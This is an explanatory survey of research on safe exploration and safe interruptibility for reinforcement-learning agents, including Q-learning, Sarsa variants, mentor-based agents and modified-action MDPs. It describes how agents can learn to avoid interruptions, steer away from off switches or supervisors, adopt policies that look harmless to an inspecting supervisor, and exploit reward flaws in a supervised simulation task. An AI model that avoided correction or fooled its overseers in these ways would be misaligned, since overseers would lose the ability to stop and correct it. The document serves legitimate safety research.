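An agent design from April 2026, Golden Handcuffs, gets its caution from the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. It has one or more trusted mentors and acts in three ways:

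- If the predicted value of its best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.
- At step t, it also starts a mentor rollout with probability t^(−1/3). In a rollout, a mentor acts for a while and the agent learns from the results. The probability is 1% at step one million and 0.1% at step one billion.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected return under its beliefs.

The agent predicts values as if no mentor would step in, so the prospect of rescue doesn't make a risky plan look better. It scales values so that a reward of 1 on every future step has value 1 and a reward of −L on every future step has value −L.

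To see the effect of L, suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.8. The agent gives a 99% chance to a new plan being worth 1, and a 1% chance to a model in which the new plan brings −L forever.

| L | Expected value of the new plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 | New plan |
| 100 | 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 | Familiar plan |
| 1,000 | 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 | Familiar plan |

The new plan can add at most 0.2, so with L = 1,000 the agent rejects it unless the chance of −L is below about 0.02%. If even the best available plan has more than about a 0.2% chance of −L, its value is below −1 and a mentor takes over.

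Ordinary life doesn't keep setting off this alarm, because the agent learns from good results. A model that predicts −L for washing plates loses probability every time the robot washes plates and nothing terrible happens. A model that predicts −L for the first opening of the gas valve has not yet made a wrong prediction, so it keeps its share. The expected number of steps on which the value falls to −1 is at most

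L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the probability that the agent gave to the true environment at the start. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. That's a lot of supervision, but it doesn't grow however long the agent runs.

By the capability theorem, the agent's regret relative to its best mentor over T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε > 0. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step after a million steps is around 1%. The total time in mentor rollouts grows roughly as T^(2/3) log T, so its share of all steps also shrinks toward zero. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also eventually matches its mentor and queries it less and less often, but their theorems give no rate for either.

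### Which events the safety theorem covers

The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs depends on the stopping complexity of a history, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, without looking further. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare a closely related measure to telling a driver which exit to take. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short instruction even if the bridge is far away. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't a valid instruction, because the driver can't recognise that exit on reaching it.

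"The first time the gas valve opens" is likewise a short instruction for stopping. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that checks whether an event E has just happened. The theorem states that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language. One value of L protects against every event simple enough to satisfy the inequality, including events that nobody has thought of. The guarantee is also absolute, whereas Cohen and Hutter's holds with a probability that approaches 1 as β does.

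The required L doubles with each extra bit of description, and mentors do more work as L grows. The same theorem shows how much more, if the event is simply "the agent takes a step". Mentors must then take every step until the count n satisfies roughly

n log²(n + 1) > 2^k

where k is the number of extra bits needed to describe the harmful event that L guards against. For k = 40, mentors have to take about the first 1.2 billion steps. At one action per second, that is 38 years. A smaller L saves this labour but leaves more events outside the guarantee.

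The theorem may not cover many real harms. A short program can check whether a valve has opened, but checking whether the robot has slowly damaged its owner's health could require a long one that includes a description of a healthy person. The theorem covers such a harm only if L is enormous or the harm always follows some simpler event that has never happened before.

The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened. If the robot could find a much better way to run the house than any mentor could, achieving it may be a simple event that has never happened, so the agent won't be the first to cause it. More adventurous mentors would relax this limit, but the whole guarantee depends on the mentors' own safety. They must be available whenever the value falls, and they must act safely from situations that the agent or another mentor has created. A mentor may also be unable to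 stop an unrestricted second agent that the first one has built.

Finally, no computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every environment that a program could generate, even a program that never finishes. Cohen and Hutter's version can restrict the models to those that run within set limits, but it is still far too slow to be practical. Engineers would have to approximate either agent, for instance with neural networks, and the proofs wouldn't necessarily hold for the approximations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same pessimism to training that keeps an agent close to an imitation of a trusted person. Its agent can decline to act when the imitation is too uncertain, so it may need a person on call indefinitely.

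### Asking for help in unfamiliar places

A more practical agent needs a narrower assumption about the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking its mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

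The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds an assumption called local generalisation, which says that an action the mentor considers right in one state is almost as safe in similar states. At each step, their agent works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do and checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a sufficiently similar state. It takes the action if so, and otherwise asks the mentor. The agent never needs to see a reward, so hidden rewards do not affect it.

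The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T. This regret compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an early disaster counts against the agent forever. Plaut and colleagues criticise Cohen and Hutter's guarantees for comparing the two only from wherever the agent has ended up.

The weakness is that the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps when n numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, an agent with n = 1 asks on about 3% of its first million steps, and one with n = 10 asks on about 53%. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the agent would need a much more compact description of what makes two situations similar.

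### When the designer can state the cost

Most engineering work on safe exploration assumes more knowledge. In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget d. *SHAPO* (2026) describes the main aim as learning a good policy while keeping the total cost over training low. It also aims to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally do great damage.

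*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy that already respects the budget. This policy might come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5.

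The agent looks for better policies inside a learned simulation, where each trial ends when the cautious policy would take over. The trial's final reward is a low estimate of what that policy would then earn, so the agent learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely earn more. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every training episode and its average regret shrinks towards zero. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept to its safety limit throughout.

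Unlike Golden Handcuffs, SOOPER runs on real hardware, and it is pessimistic about how the car will move. The proof assumes the motion is smooth, with known limits, and that someone resets the car after each episode. Its budget applies to expected cost, so a single run can exceed it. Most importantly, the designer has to define what counts as a cost, and the agent has to observe that cost as it acts. Hitting a tyre is easy to define and detect. For a household robot, the designer would need to list the harms in advance and install sensors that register them even when the owner is out. A good mentor may avoid many of these harms without having written them down.

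## Safe interruptibility and its proofs

When a mentor, a safety program or an owner takes control of a learning agent, this also changes the experience the agent learns from. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Sorting earns 0.6 points per step, walking outside earns 0, and carrying a box earns 1. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot earns nothing.

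Suppose the robot can keep carrying boxes once it is outside. Without rain, it earns close to 1 point per step in the long run, so going outside is better than sorting. Now suppose there is a 50% chance at each outdoor step that a person carries the robot in. An average trip then takes three steps, one to walk out and two outdoors, and brings in one box. The robot earns a third of a point per step and does better by staying inside. The reward function is still correct, but the robot has learned from the rescues to avoid the more important job.

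### Why deleting interrupted episodes can fail

Deleting every episode that contains an interruption does not always remove this bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample in which an agent first chooses between actions a and b. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a random fork and is worth γ/3 on average over both branches, so b is better.

Suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters the worse branch, and the software deletes those episodes. The remaining records contain only the better branch, which is worth 2/3, so *a* appears to be worth 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for *a* rises from 0.30 to 0.60, while *b* stays at 0.45. The agent switches from *b* to *a*, which also makes interruptions more frequent. More data doesn't correct the mistake, and the bias can remain even if the operator lets a small fixed share of worse-branch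 episodes continue.

People tend to stop a robot when things are going badly, so the episodes without interruptions are not a fair sample.

### Imposing actions on the agent

Orseau and Armstrong propose that the operator temporarily change what the robot does, instead of changing what happens to it. When it rains, the operator sends a signal and the robot drives itself inside.

This difference matters even for Q-learning. If a person carries the robot in, the recorded action is "carry a box" and the result is being inside with 0 points, so Q-learning lowers the value of carrying boxes. If the robot drives inside on command, the recorded action is "drive inside", so the value of carrying boxes doesn't change.

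An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the history h calls for an interruption. It could be 1 when an operator sends a signal, or when the robot detects that it is at the edge of a cliff.
- The bound θ, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability of an interruption. It can change over time.
- The interruption policy π^INT chooses the actions during an interruption, such as stopping or backing away.

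The agent's own policy π is called the base policy. The policy that the agent actually follows is a mixture of the two:

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

If the owner presses the stop button while the household robot is at the sink, with ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, the robot following the mixed policy stands still about 90.3% of the time. It washes carefully 9.3% of the time, down from 93.3%, and washes fast 0.3% of the time, down from 3.3%.

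The bound θ is part of the agent. It describes how likely the robot is to obey a button press, not how often people press the button. With θ = 0.9, the robot ignores one press in ten. The definition of safe interruptibility therefore requires θ to rise towards 1.

### What the definition requires

A safely interruptible agent should eventually act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. To state this precisely, let h_t be the history up to time t of an agent that has been following the mixed policy, interruptions included. Let V\*(h_t) be the best return that any policy could achieve from that point if there were no more interruptions, and let V^π(h_t) be the return of the base policy under the same assumption. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of bounds θ_t rising to 1 for which

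V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0

This is the strong version. The weak version only requires the average of this difference over time to shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes on an ever smaller share of steps. Both versions score the agent's policy from wherever past interruptions have left the agent, ignoring possible future interruptions.

An agent that already has the best policy for a known environment meets the definition trivially, because an operator can override that policy without changing it. The definition is harder to meet when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

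The word "interruptibility" now often has a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. The 2016 definition assumes that the mechanism works and covers only what the agent learns from being interrupted.

### Why maximising interrupted reward leads to avoidance

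Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and γ = 0.5 to show how avoidance can arise. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

| Policy | Return from state 1 without interruptions | Return from state 1 with θ of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
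| Always choose a | 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 | Less than 1.75 |
| Always choose b | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 | 1.8 |

The figure of 1.75 is the sum of three parts. The first step earns 1. The second step is in state 2, where the agent earns 1 at most half the time, so after discounting it adds at most 0.25. All later steps together add at most 0.5, even if each earns a full point. The actual return is lower because the operator can interrupt some of those later steps too.

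An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects therefore chooses b and never enters state 2. Nobody interrupts it from then on. But without interruptions its policy is worth 1.8, while the best policy is worth 2. This difference of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition.

Such an agent can avoid interruptions without any concept of a button or an operator. It picks the path with the highest return, and interruptions lower a path's return by replacing good actions with worse ones.

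### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof assumes a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, bounded rewards and the usual learning rates. It also assumes that the base policy's exploration fades out, and that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. The argument has three steps:

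1. Once the agent has taken a given action in a given state, the probabilities of the reward and the next state don't depend on whether the agent or the operator chose the action, and Q-learning's update ignores what the agent does next. The correct values Q\* are therefore the same for every θ.
2. Because the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its estimates converge to Q\*.
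3. As exploration fades out, the base policy increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates, which are the best actions without interruptions. The difference in the definition therefore shrinks to zero.

In the two-state example, Q-learning's estimates in state 1 approach 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b. The agent keeps choosing action a, even if the operator interrupts half of its visits to state 2. It then collects less than 1.75, while an agent that avoided interruptions would collect 1.8. The designer has to accept this loss of reward to get an agent that doesn't avoid the operator.

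Sarsa fails because its update uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Once its exploration has faded out, the average target of its update is

r + γ [θI × (value of the imposed action) + (1 − θI) × (highest value)]

where both values are for the next state. Orseau and Armstrong show that repeated updates towards this target shrink the error by a factor of at least γ each time, apart from noise that fades with exploration. Sarsa therefore converges too, but to the values of the interrupted policy. In the two-state example, it learns to choose b.

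Sarsa can also learn to seek interruptions. With ε fixed at 0.1, its estimate for carrying the plates to the sink settles around 4.18, because the household robot sometimes washes fast or stands still by accident. If the owner takes over at the sink every evening and makes the robot wash carefully, the estimate rises to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the takeover makes going to the sink look better.

Safe Sarsa, a small change to the Sarsa update, removes both effects. When the operator interrupts the agent, the update uses the value of an action sampled from the agent's base policy instead of the value of the imposed action. The agent doesn't carry out the sampled action.

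Suppose again that the estimate for carrying the plates is 2.0 and α = 0.5, and that the owner stops the robot at the sink. Ordinary Sarsa uses the value of standing still and updates the estimate to 1.5. Safe Sarsa will most likely draw careful washing, which updates it to 3.3. Averaged over all the actions Safe Sarsa might draw, the new estimate is about 3.09, the same as for a Sarsa robot that nobody interrupts.

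Safe Sarsa still accounts for the agent's own exploration, so it keeps Sarsa's caution near a cliff while the agent is exploring. As exploration fades out, its values approach Q\*. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the same sense as Q-learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extended the framework to other ways of changing an agent's actions.

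The repair works for one-step Sarsa. A common variant, Sarsa(λ), passes each reward back through many earlier steps, some of which may contain imposed actions. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) left a safe version of Sarsa(λ) as an open problem. They suggested starting with tasks of limited length, where the software might be able to erase the effects of interrupted trials.

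### Why obedience has to increase slowly

If the operator interrupts the agent every time it reaches a certain state and the agent always obeys, the agent never tries any other action there, so its estimates for those actions stay wrong. The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, but less and less often.

For a table-based learner with m actions, Orseau and Armstrong give this schedule, where n is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1:

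ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

In the worst case, the operator calls for an interruption on every visit. To try an action that is neither its current favourite nor the imposed one, the agent must escape the interruption, explore, and then pick that action at random. The probability of all three on visit n is

(1 − θ) × ε × 1/m = cc′/(mn)

These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the agent tries the action infinitely often. If θ instead rose as 1 − 1/n, with ε still at 1/√n, the probability would be 1/(m n^1.5), which has a finite sum. With three actions (m = 3), the agent would try the action only 0.87 times in total, on average.

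The next table applies the schedule to the household robot, assuming the owner presses the stop button on each of the robot's first 10,000 visits to the sink. The robot has three actions there, and c = 1.

| | c′ = 1 | c′ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ignoring the 10,000th press | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of ignored presses | 199 | 20 |
| Expected number of times it washes fast | 3.3 | 0.33 |

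A smaller c′ makes the robot obey more often but learn more slowly, because it has fewer chances to try anything else. For a robot that already avoids fast washing, the last row is the number of floods the owner tried but failed to prevent.

Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule that depends only on the total number of steps t, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

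Åslund and colleagues show that θ can rise faster, as 1 − c′/n with c′ below 1, if the base policy never stops exploring. Each action then keeps some minimum probability, so only the chance of escaping an interruption has to shrink slowly. With c′ just under 1, the household robot would ignore about 10 of its first 10,000 stop commands instead of 199.

An agent that never stops exploring keeps making exploratory mistakes, but Åslund and colleagues argue that some lasting randomness can be useful when the operator can't interrupt every state. In their example, the operator can interrupt the agent in state y but not in state z. An attacker or a faulty sensor makes z look like y, and the action that is best in y traps the agent in z. The agent stays trapped if it always takes the action it estimates to be best, but sometimes trying another action can return it to a state where the operator can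 interrupt it. To limit the harm from lasting exploration, they propose ranking actions by estimated value and reducing the probability of choosing the lowest-ranked ones to zero over time. This requires the designer to know roughly how many actions are unsafe.

### An agent that can learn any computable environment

Q-learning's guarantee applies to environments with a finite set of states that the agent can always revisit. Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether a far more capable learner could be safely interruptible, since some researchers had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward.

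For this they used an idealised agent from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). The agent has a list of all deterministic environments that a program could generate. It follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen, and moves down the list when an observation rules that environment out. At random times it also explores by taking a series of random actions, and these series gradually get longer.

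Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often. In the original design, a series of random actions started at step t with probability 1/t, and θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t). At that rate, the agent would ignore 38% of interruptions after a million steps. If the probability of starting falls roughly as 1/√t instead, θ can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), and the agent would ignore about 7%. They also stopped the agent from switching to a new environment on its list between explorations, mainly to simplify the proof.

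They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The agent never moves past the true environment on its list, because no observation can rule that environment out, so it eventually settles on some entry. Suppose it settled on a wrong entry whose policy did noticeably worse on a lasting share of steps. On each of those steps, some fixed number of the right actions would reveal the mistake. The agent's random explorations eventually become longer than that number. The chance that an exploration starts at the right time, escapes interruption and contains the right actions keeps falling, but slowly enough that such an exploration almost certainly occurs eventually. The agent would then have ruled out the wrong entry, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled there. Since exploration also takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time, the average difference in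 value goes to zero.

The theorem shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. It is less useful for designing agents. No computer can run the agent, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy can meet even the weak standard in this class, because a program could simulate any such policy and reward every action except the one the policy chooses. An agent in an inescapable trap also meets this standard, so it can be safely interruptible after it has caused a disaster.

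### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies several agents that learn at the same time. In its example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely and take the small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. If there is snow on the road, Adam is still able to brake but is afraid to.

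Bob never interrupts his own car, but the car learns from Adam's braking as part of the traffic. A learning rule that ignores interruptions to the car it controls therefore gives no protection. The same effect would let a malicious Adam train Bob's car to drive dangerously.

The 2016 definition also doesn't carry over easily, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and the learners may never settle on a stable pair of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns single updates instead of the final policy. It has two conditions:

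- There is some sequence of θ rising to 1 under which the agents still try everything infinitely often.
- Given the agents' current values, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next values don't depend on θ.

The second condition can be written as

P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t)

For a single agent, Q-learning meets this condition and Sarsa doesn't. The condition doesn't require the agents to learn good policies. Interruptions make some updates more frequent than others, so they can still affect which of several stable outcomes the agents reach.

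Whether a group of Q-learners meets the conditions depends on what each agent can observe. Joint action learners observe every agent's action and keep a value for each combination of actions. Given that Adam's car braked and Bob's car sped up, the reward and the next state don't depend on whether a person caused the braking. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners are dynamically safely interruptible. The drawback is the size of the table of values, which needs 100,000 entries per state for five cars with ten actions each.

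El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners, which store values only for their own actions, are not safely interruptible even in a game with one state. Agents A and B each play 0 or 1, and both earn 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1. When A plays 0, it earns a point only if B is not interrupted, explores and picks 0, which has probability (1 − θ) × ε/2. With ε = 0.2, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% with θ = 0.9. The rewards that A uses to update its value for 0 therefore depend on θ.

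If both agents are interrupted nearly all the time, A learns that 0 almost never matches and 1 almost always does, because B keeps playing 1. B learns the opposite, because A keeps playing 0. When the interruptions stop, A plays 1 and B plays 0, and they earn nothing until they relearn.

El Mhamdi and colleagues repair independent learners by giving every agent a signal of whether any agent was interrupted on that step. The agents skip the update for interrupted steps. Deleting whole episodes caused a bias earlier because it removed the bad results of an action after they had occurred. Here, the agents skip a step based on whether an interruption occurred when they chose their actions. That doesn't depend on the results, so the remaining steps are a fair sample. In the matching game, A sees a match on 10% of the remaining steps, whatever θ is.

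This repair can discard most of the data. If all the agents are in states that call for interruption and θ = 0.9, two agents can learn from 1% of steps and five agents from 0.001%.

The agents' obedience also has to increase more slowly, because all of them may need to escape interruption and explore at the same moment. For k agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues set both ε and 1 − θ to a constant divided by the k-th root of n. This seems to be an error. In their proof, the probability that all the agents escape interruption and explore together is proportional to ε^k × (1 − θ)^k. With these values it falls as 1/n², so the agents might try some combinations only finitely often. With the 2k-th root, it falls as 1/n, and the schedule matches the √n that Orseau and Armstrong use for a single agent. Five agents with a constant of 1 would then each ignore a quarter of their interruptions even after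 a million visits to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues' other schedule, based on log t, doesn't have this error.

### Limits of the guarantee

Safe interruptibility is a long-run property. None of these theorems bounds how long the agent may avoid interruptions before its estimates become accurate, or how much harm it may do in that time. An operator who starts with an untrained robot can't tell from them whether its bias toward avoiding interruptions will last a day or ten years.

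Continued exploration conflicts with one of the main reasons for interrupting an agent, which is to prevent dangerous actions. If an operator stops the robot at the edge of a cliff, the Q-learning proof requires the robot to ignore the command infinitely often and try every action there, including going over. In practice, a designer could make the robot obey every time and accept that it never learns the value of the blocked actions. The theorem would then no longer apply, but Q-learning's updates would still not penalise the agent's own actions for the interruptions.

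Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, and they design their agent to learn nothing from being interrupted. If the household robot's reward function omits water damage to the floor, the robot will try to wash fast every evening, even if the owner stops it each time. Saunders and colleagues instead penalized their agent for each blocked action so that it would learn to stop proposing such actions. A designer has to decide whether the agent should treat an interruption as a correction to learn from or as an outside event to ignore.

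The result for Q-learning applies only if the interruption replaces the agent's action. In the off-switch test of Leike and colleagues, an interruption instead changes the environment, holding the agent in place until the episode ends whatever action it chooses. Even when the interruption does replace the action, the agent is only indifferent to the button. If the quickest way to the sink is to drive over the button's cable and break it, a safely interruptible robot has no reason to take a longer route.

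Agents with memory can have trouble when they regain control after an override. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone to fly to a destination through traffic it could only partly see. Its neural network kept a running memory of the flight. During training, the network received no credit or blame for actions that an override had replaced. After training, the drone obeyed every override.

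Conrad and colleagues then ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. In 15% of the pairs, the drone crashed after getting control back but did not crash in the uninterrupted flight. In 23%, it failed a mission that it completed when uninterrupted. The override had moved the drone off course and disturbed its memory. When the researchers copied the disturbed memory into an uninterrupted drone, crashes became more frequent even though the drone's position had not changed.

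Erasing the memory at the end of the override made crashes more common, because the drone also lost useful information. Telling the network when an override had replaced its action, and what action it had proposed, worked better. The best of three designs of this kind reduced crashes by 74% and lost missions by 69%. These were two-dimensional simulations, but they show that an agent can learn in a way that discounts interruptions and still handle them badly.

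Scheduled interruptions remain an open problem. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that stops every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. The agent shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, for instance by not starting a job it can't leave half done. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no interruption will come, so a household robot might start filling the sink at 1:59 and stop a minute later with the tap still running.

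## Which learning rules respond to being overridden

A robot may carry out a different action from the one its policy chose because its owner pressed a stop button, a safety filter forbade the action, a worn motor failed to perform it, or the robot had damaged itself earlier. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt cover all these cases with one model and work out how different learning rules respond.

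### A model for changed actions

A modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with an added action selection function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. In an ordinary MDP, this probability equals π(a | s). Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The reward and the next state depend on the action the agent actually carries out.

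The table shows what different causes do to the household robot at the sink, where its own policy explores with ε = 0.1.

| Cause | Wash carefully | Wash fast | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modification | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Owner presses stop, and the robot obeys 90% of the time | 9.3% | 0.3% | 90.3% |
| Filter forbids fast washing and rescales the rest | 96.6% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Worn motor fails on half of all attempts to wash | 46.7% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

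Self-damage fits the same form. P_A leaves the robot's actions alone until the robot harms itself, and changes them from then on.

Because P_A takes the whole policy as input, an override in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. A supervisor might stop the robot in the kitchen because a simulation shows it would flood the bathroom. If the policy is a neural network, the supervisor might inspect the network's internal activity and let the robot act only if nothing looks wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's formula for interruptions can't express either case, because it uses only the policy's probabilities for the current decision.

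### Two ways to avoid an override

An agent can avoid overrides by steering towards states where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch or moving out of a supervisor's sight. It can also have a policy that doesn't trigger the override, for example one that looks harmless to the supervisor who inspects it. Langlois and Everitt say a learning rule has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies of the first kind, and an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies of the second.

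They identify these incentives with an influence diagram, a network of arrows showing what affects what. P_A affects the reward directly by changing the action the agent carries out, and can also affect it through training if training adapts the policy to P_A. Adapting is useful only where these two routes meet. The learning rule can gain by shaping the policy if they meet at the current action, or by steering if they meet at a later state.

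Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, redrew this diagram because the original seemed to show the agent observing the override before it acted. In their version, training adapts the policy to the override rule, but the agent observes only the state when it acts. They also found that such diagrams reliably show incentives only if nothing except the agent's decision rules adapts to the rest of the system. An owner who keeps revising the override rule in response to the robot's behaviour would break this condition.

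### What four objectives converge to

Reinforcement learning algorithms optimize several objectives that lead to the same best policy in an ordinary MDP but can lead to different policies in a MAMDP.

Direct reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest total reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards those that score best. Since they use only the total, a loss caused by an override counts like any other loss. The result is the best policy for the environment with its overrides, so this objective has both incentives.

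Q-learning's objective is Bellman optimality, the equation that defines Q\* using a maximum over the next actions. P_A does not appear in this equation, so the solution is Q\* for the same environment without overrides. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid overrides or adapt its policy to them. Orseau and Armstrong proved this for interruptions, and Langlois and Everitt extended it to any action modification, including those that depend on the whole policy.

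Policy evaluation replaces the maximum with an average over the next action. That action can come from the agent's own policy, which gives

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π(b | s′) Q(s′, b)

where π always takes the action with the highest Q. P_A is missing here too, so Q is the value π would have if nobody overrode it. A standard result, the policy improvement theorem, implies that a policy which always takes the best action according to its own values is optimal. The solution is therefore again Q\* without overrides, and neither incentive arises. Langlois and Everitt call the matching algorithm Virtual Sarsa. It applies the idea behind Safe Sarsa to every kind of action modification.

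The average can instead weight each next action b by the probability that the agent carries it out, which replaces π(b | s′) with P_A(b | π, s′). This is ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa. Its values take account of overrides from the next step onwards, but not of an override now, because Q(s, a) is the value of actually carrying out action a. Empirical Sarsa can therefore learn to steer towards states with fewer overrides, but it doesn't learn to prefer an action because it is less likely to trigger an override immediately.

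| Objective | Algorithm | Steers away from overrides? | Shapes the policy to avoid them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy evaluation, agent's own next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy evaluation, executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt prove in one theorem that the three table-based algorithms converge to these solutions, using a shrinking-error argument like Orseau and Armstrong's. Convergence still requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, despite the overrides.

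Empirical Sarsa also needs a solution to exist, and sometimes none does. Suppose an agent in a single state can take 2 points and stop, lose 2 points and stop, or take 1 point and choose again, with γ = 0.9. If its policy is to choose again every time, a supervisor forces it to lose 2 points and stop. Under any policy that sometimes takes the 2 points, choosing again is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should always choose again. But if it always does, the supervisor steps in at the next choice and choosing again is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which is worse than taking the 2 points, so no policy is best according to its own values.

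### A supervisor who simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt built a small task, Simulation-Oversight, in which the objectives lead to visibly different behaviour. The agent first chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function:

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
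|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

Each algorithm trained in 100 runs of 10 million steps and learned the same policy every time. The last column gives the average reward per episode when the agent doesn't explore, calculated from the payoffs.

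| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the job properly would average 1.8.

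Q-learning assigns exploiting a value of 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. It therefore estimates the value of choosing reality as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, although the supervisor makes the agent abort nearly every time. Because of how the program broke ties, the Q-learning and Sarsa agents initially completed the real job and earned about 2 points. Training then turned this gain into a large loss for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa.

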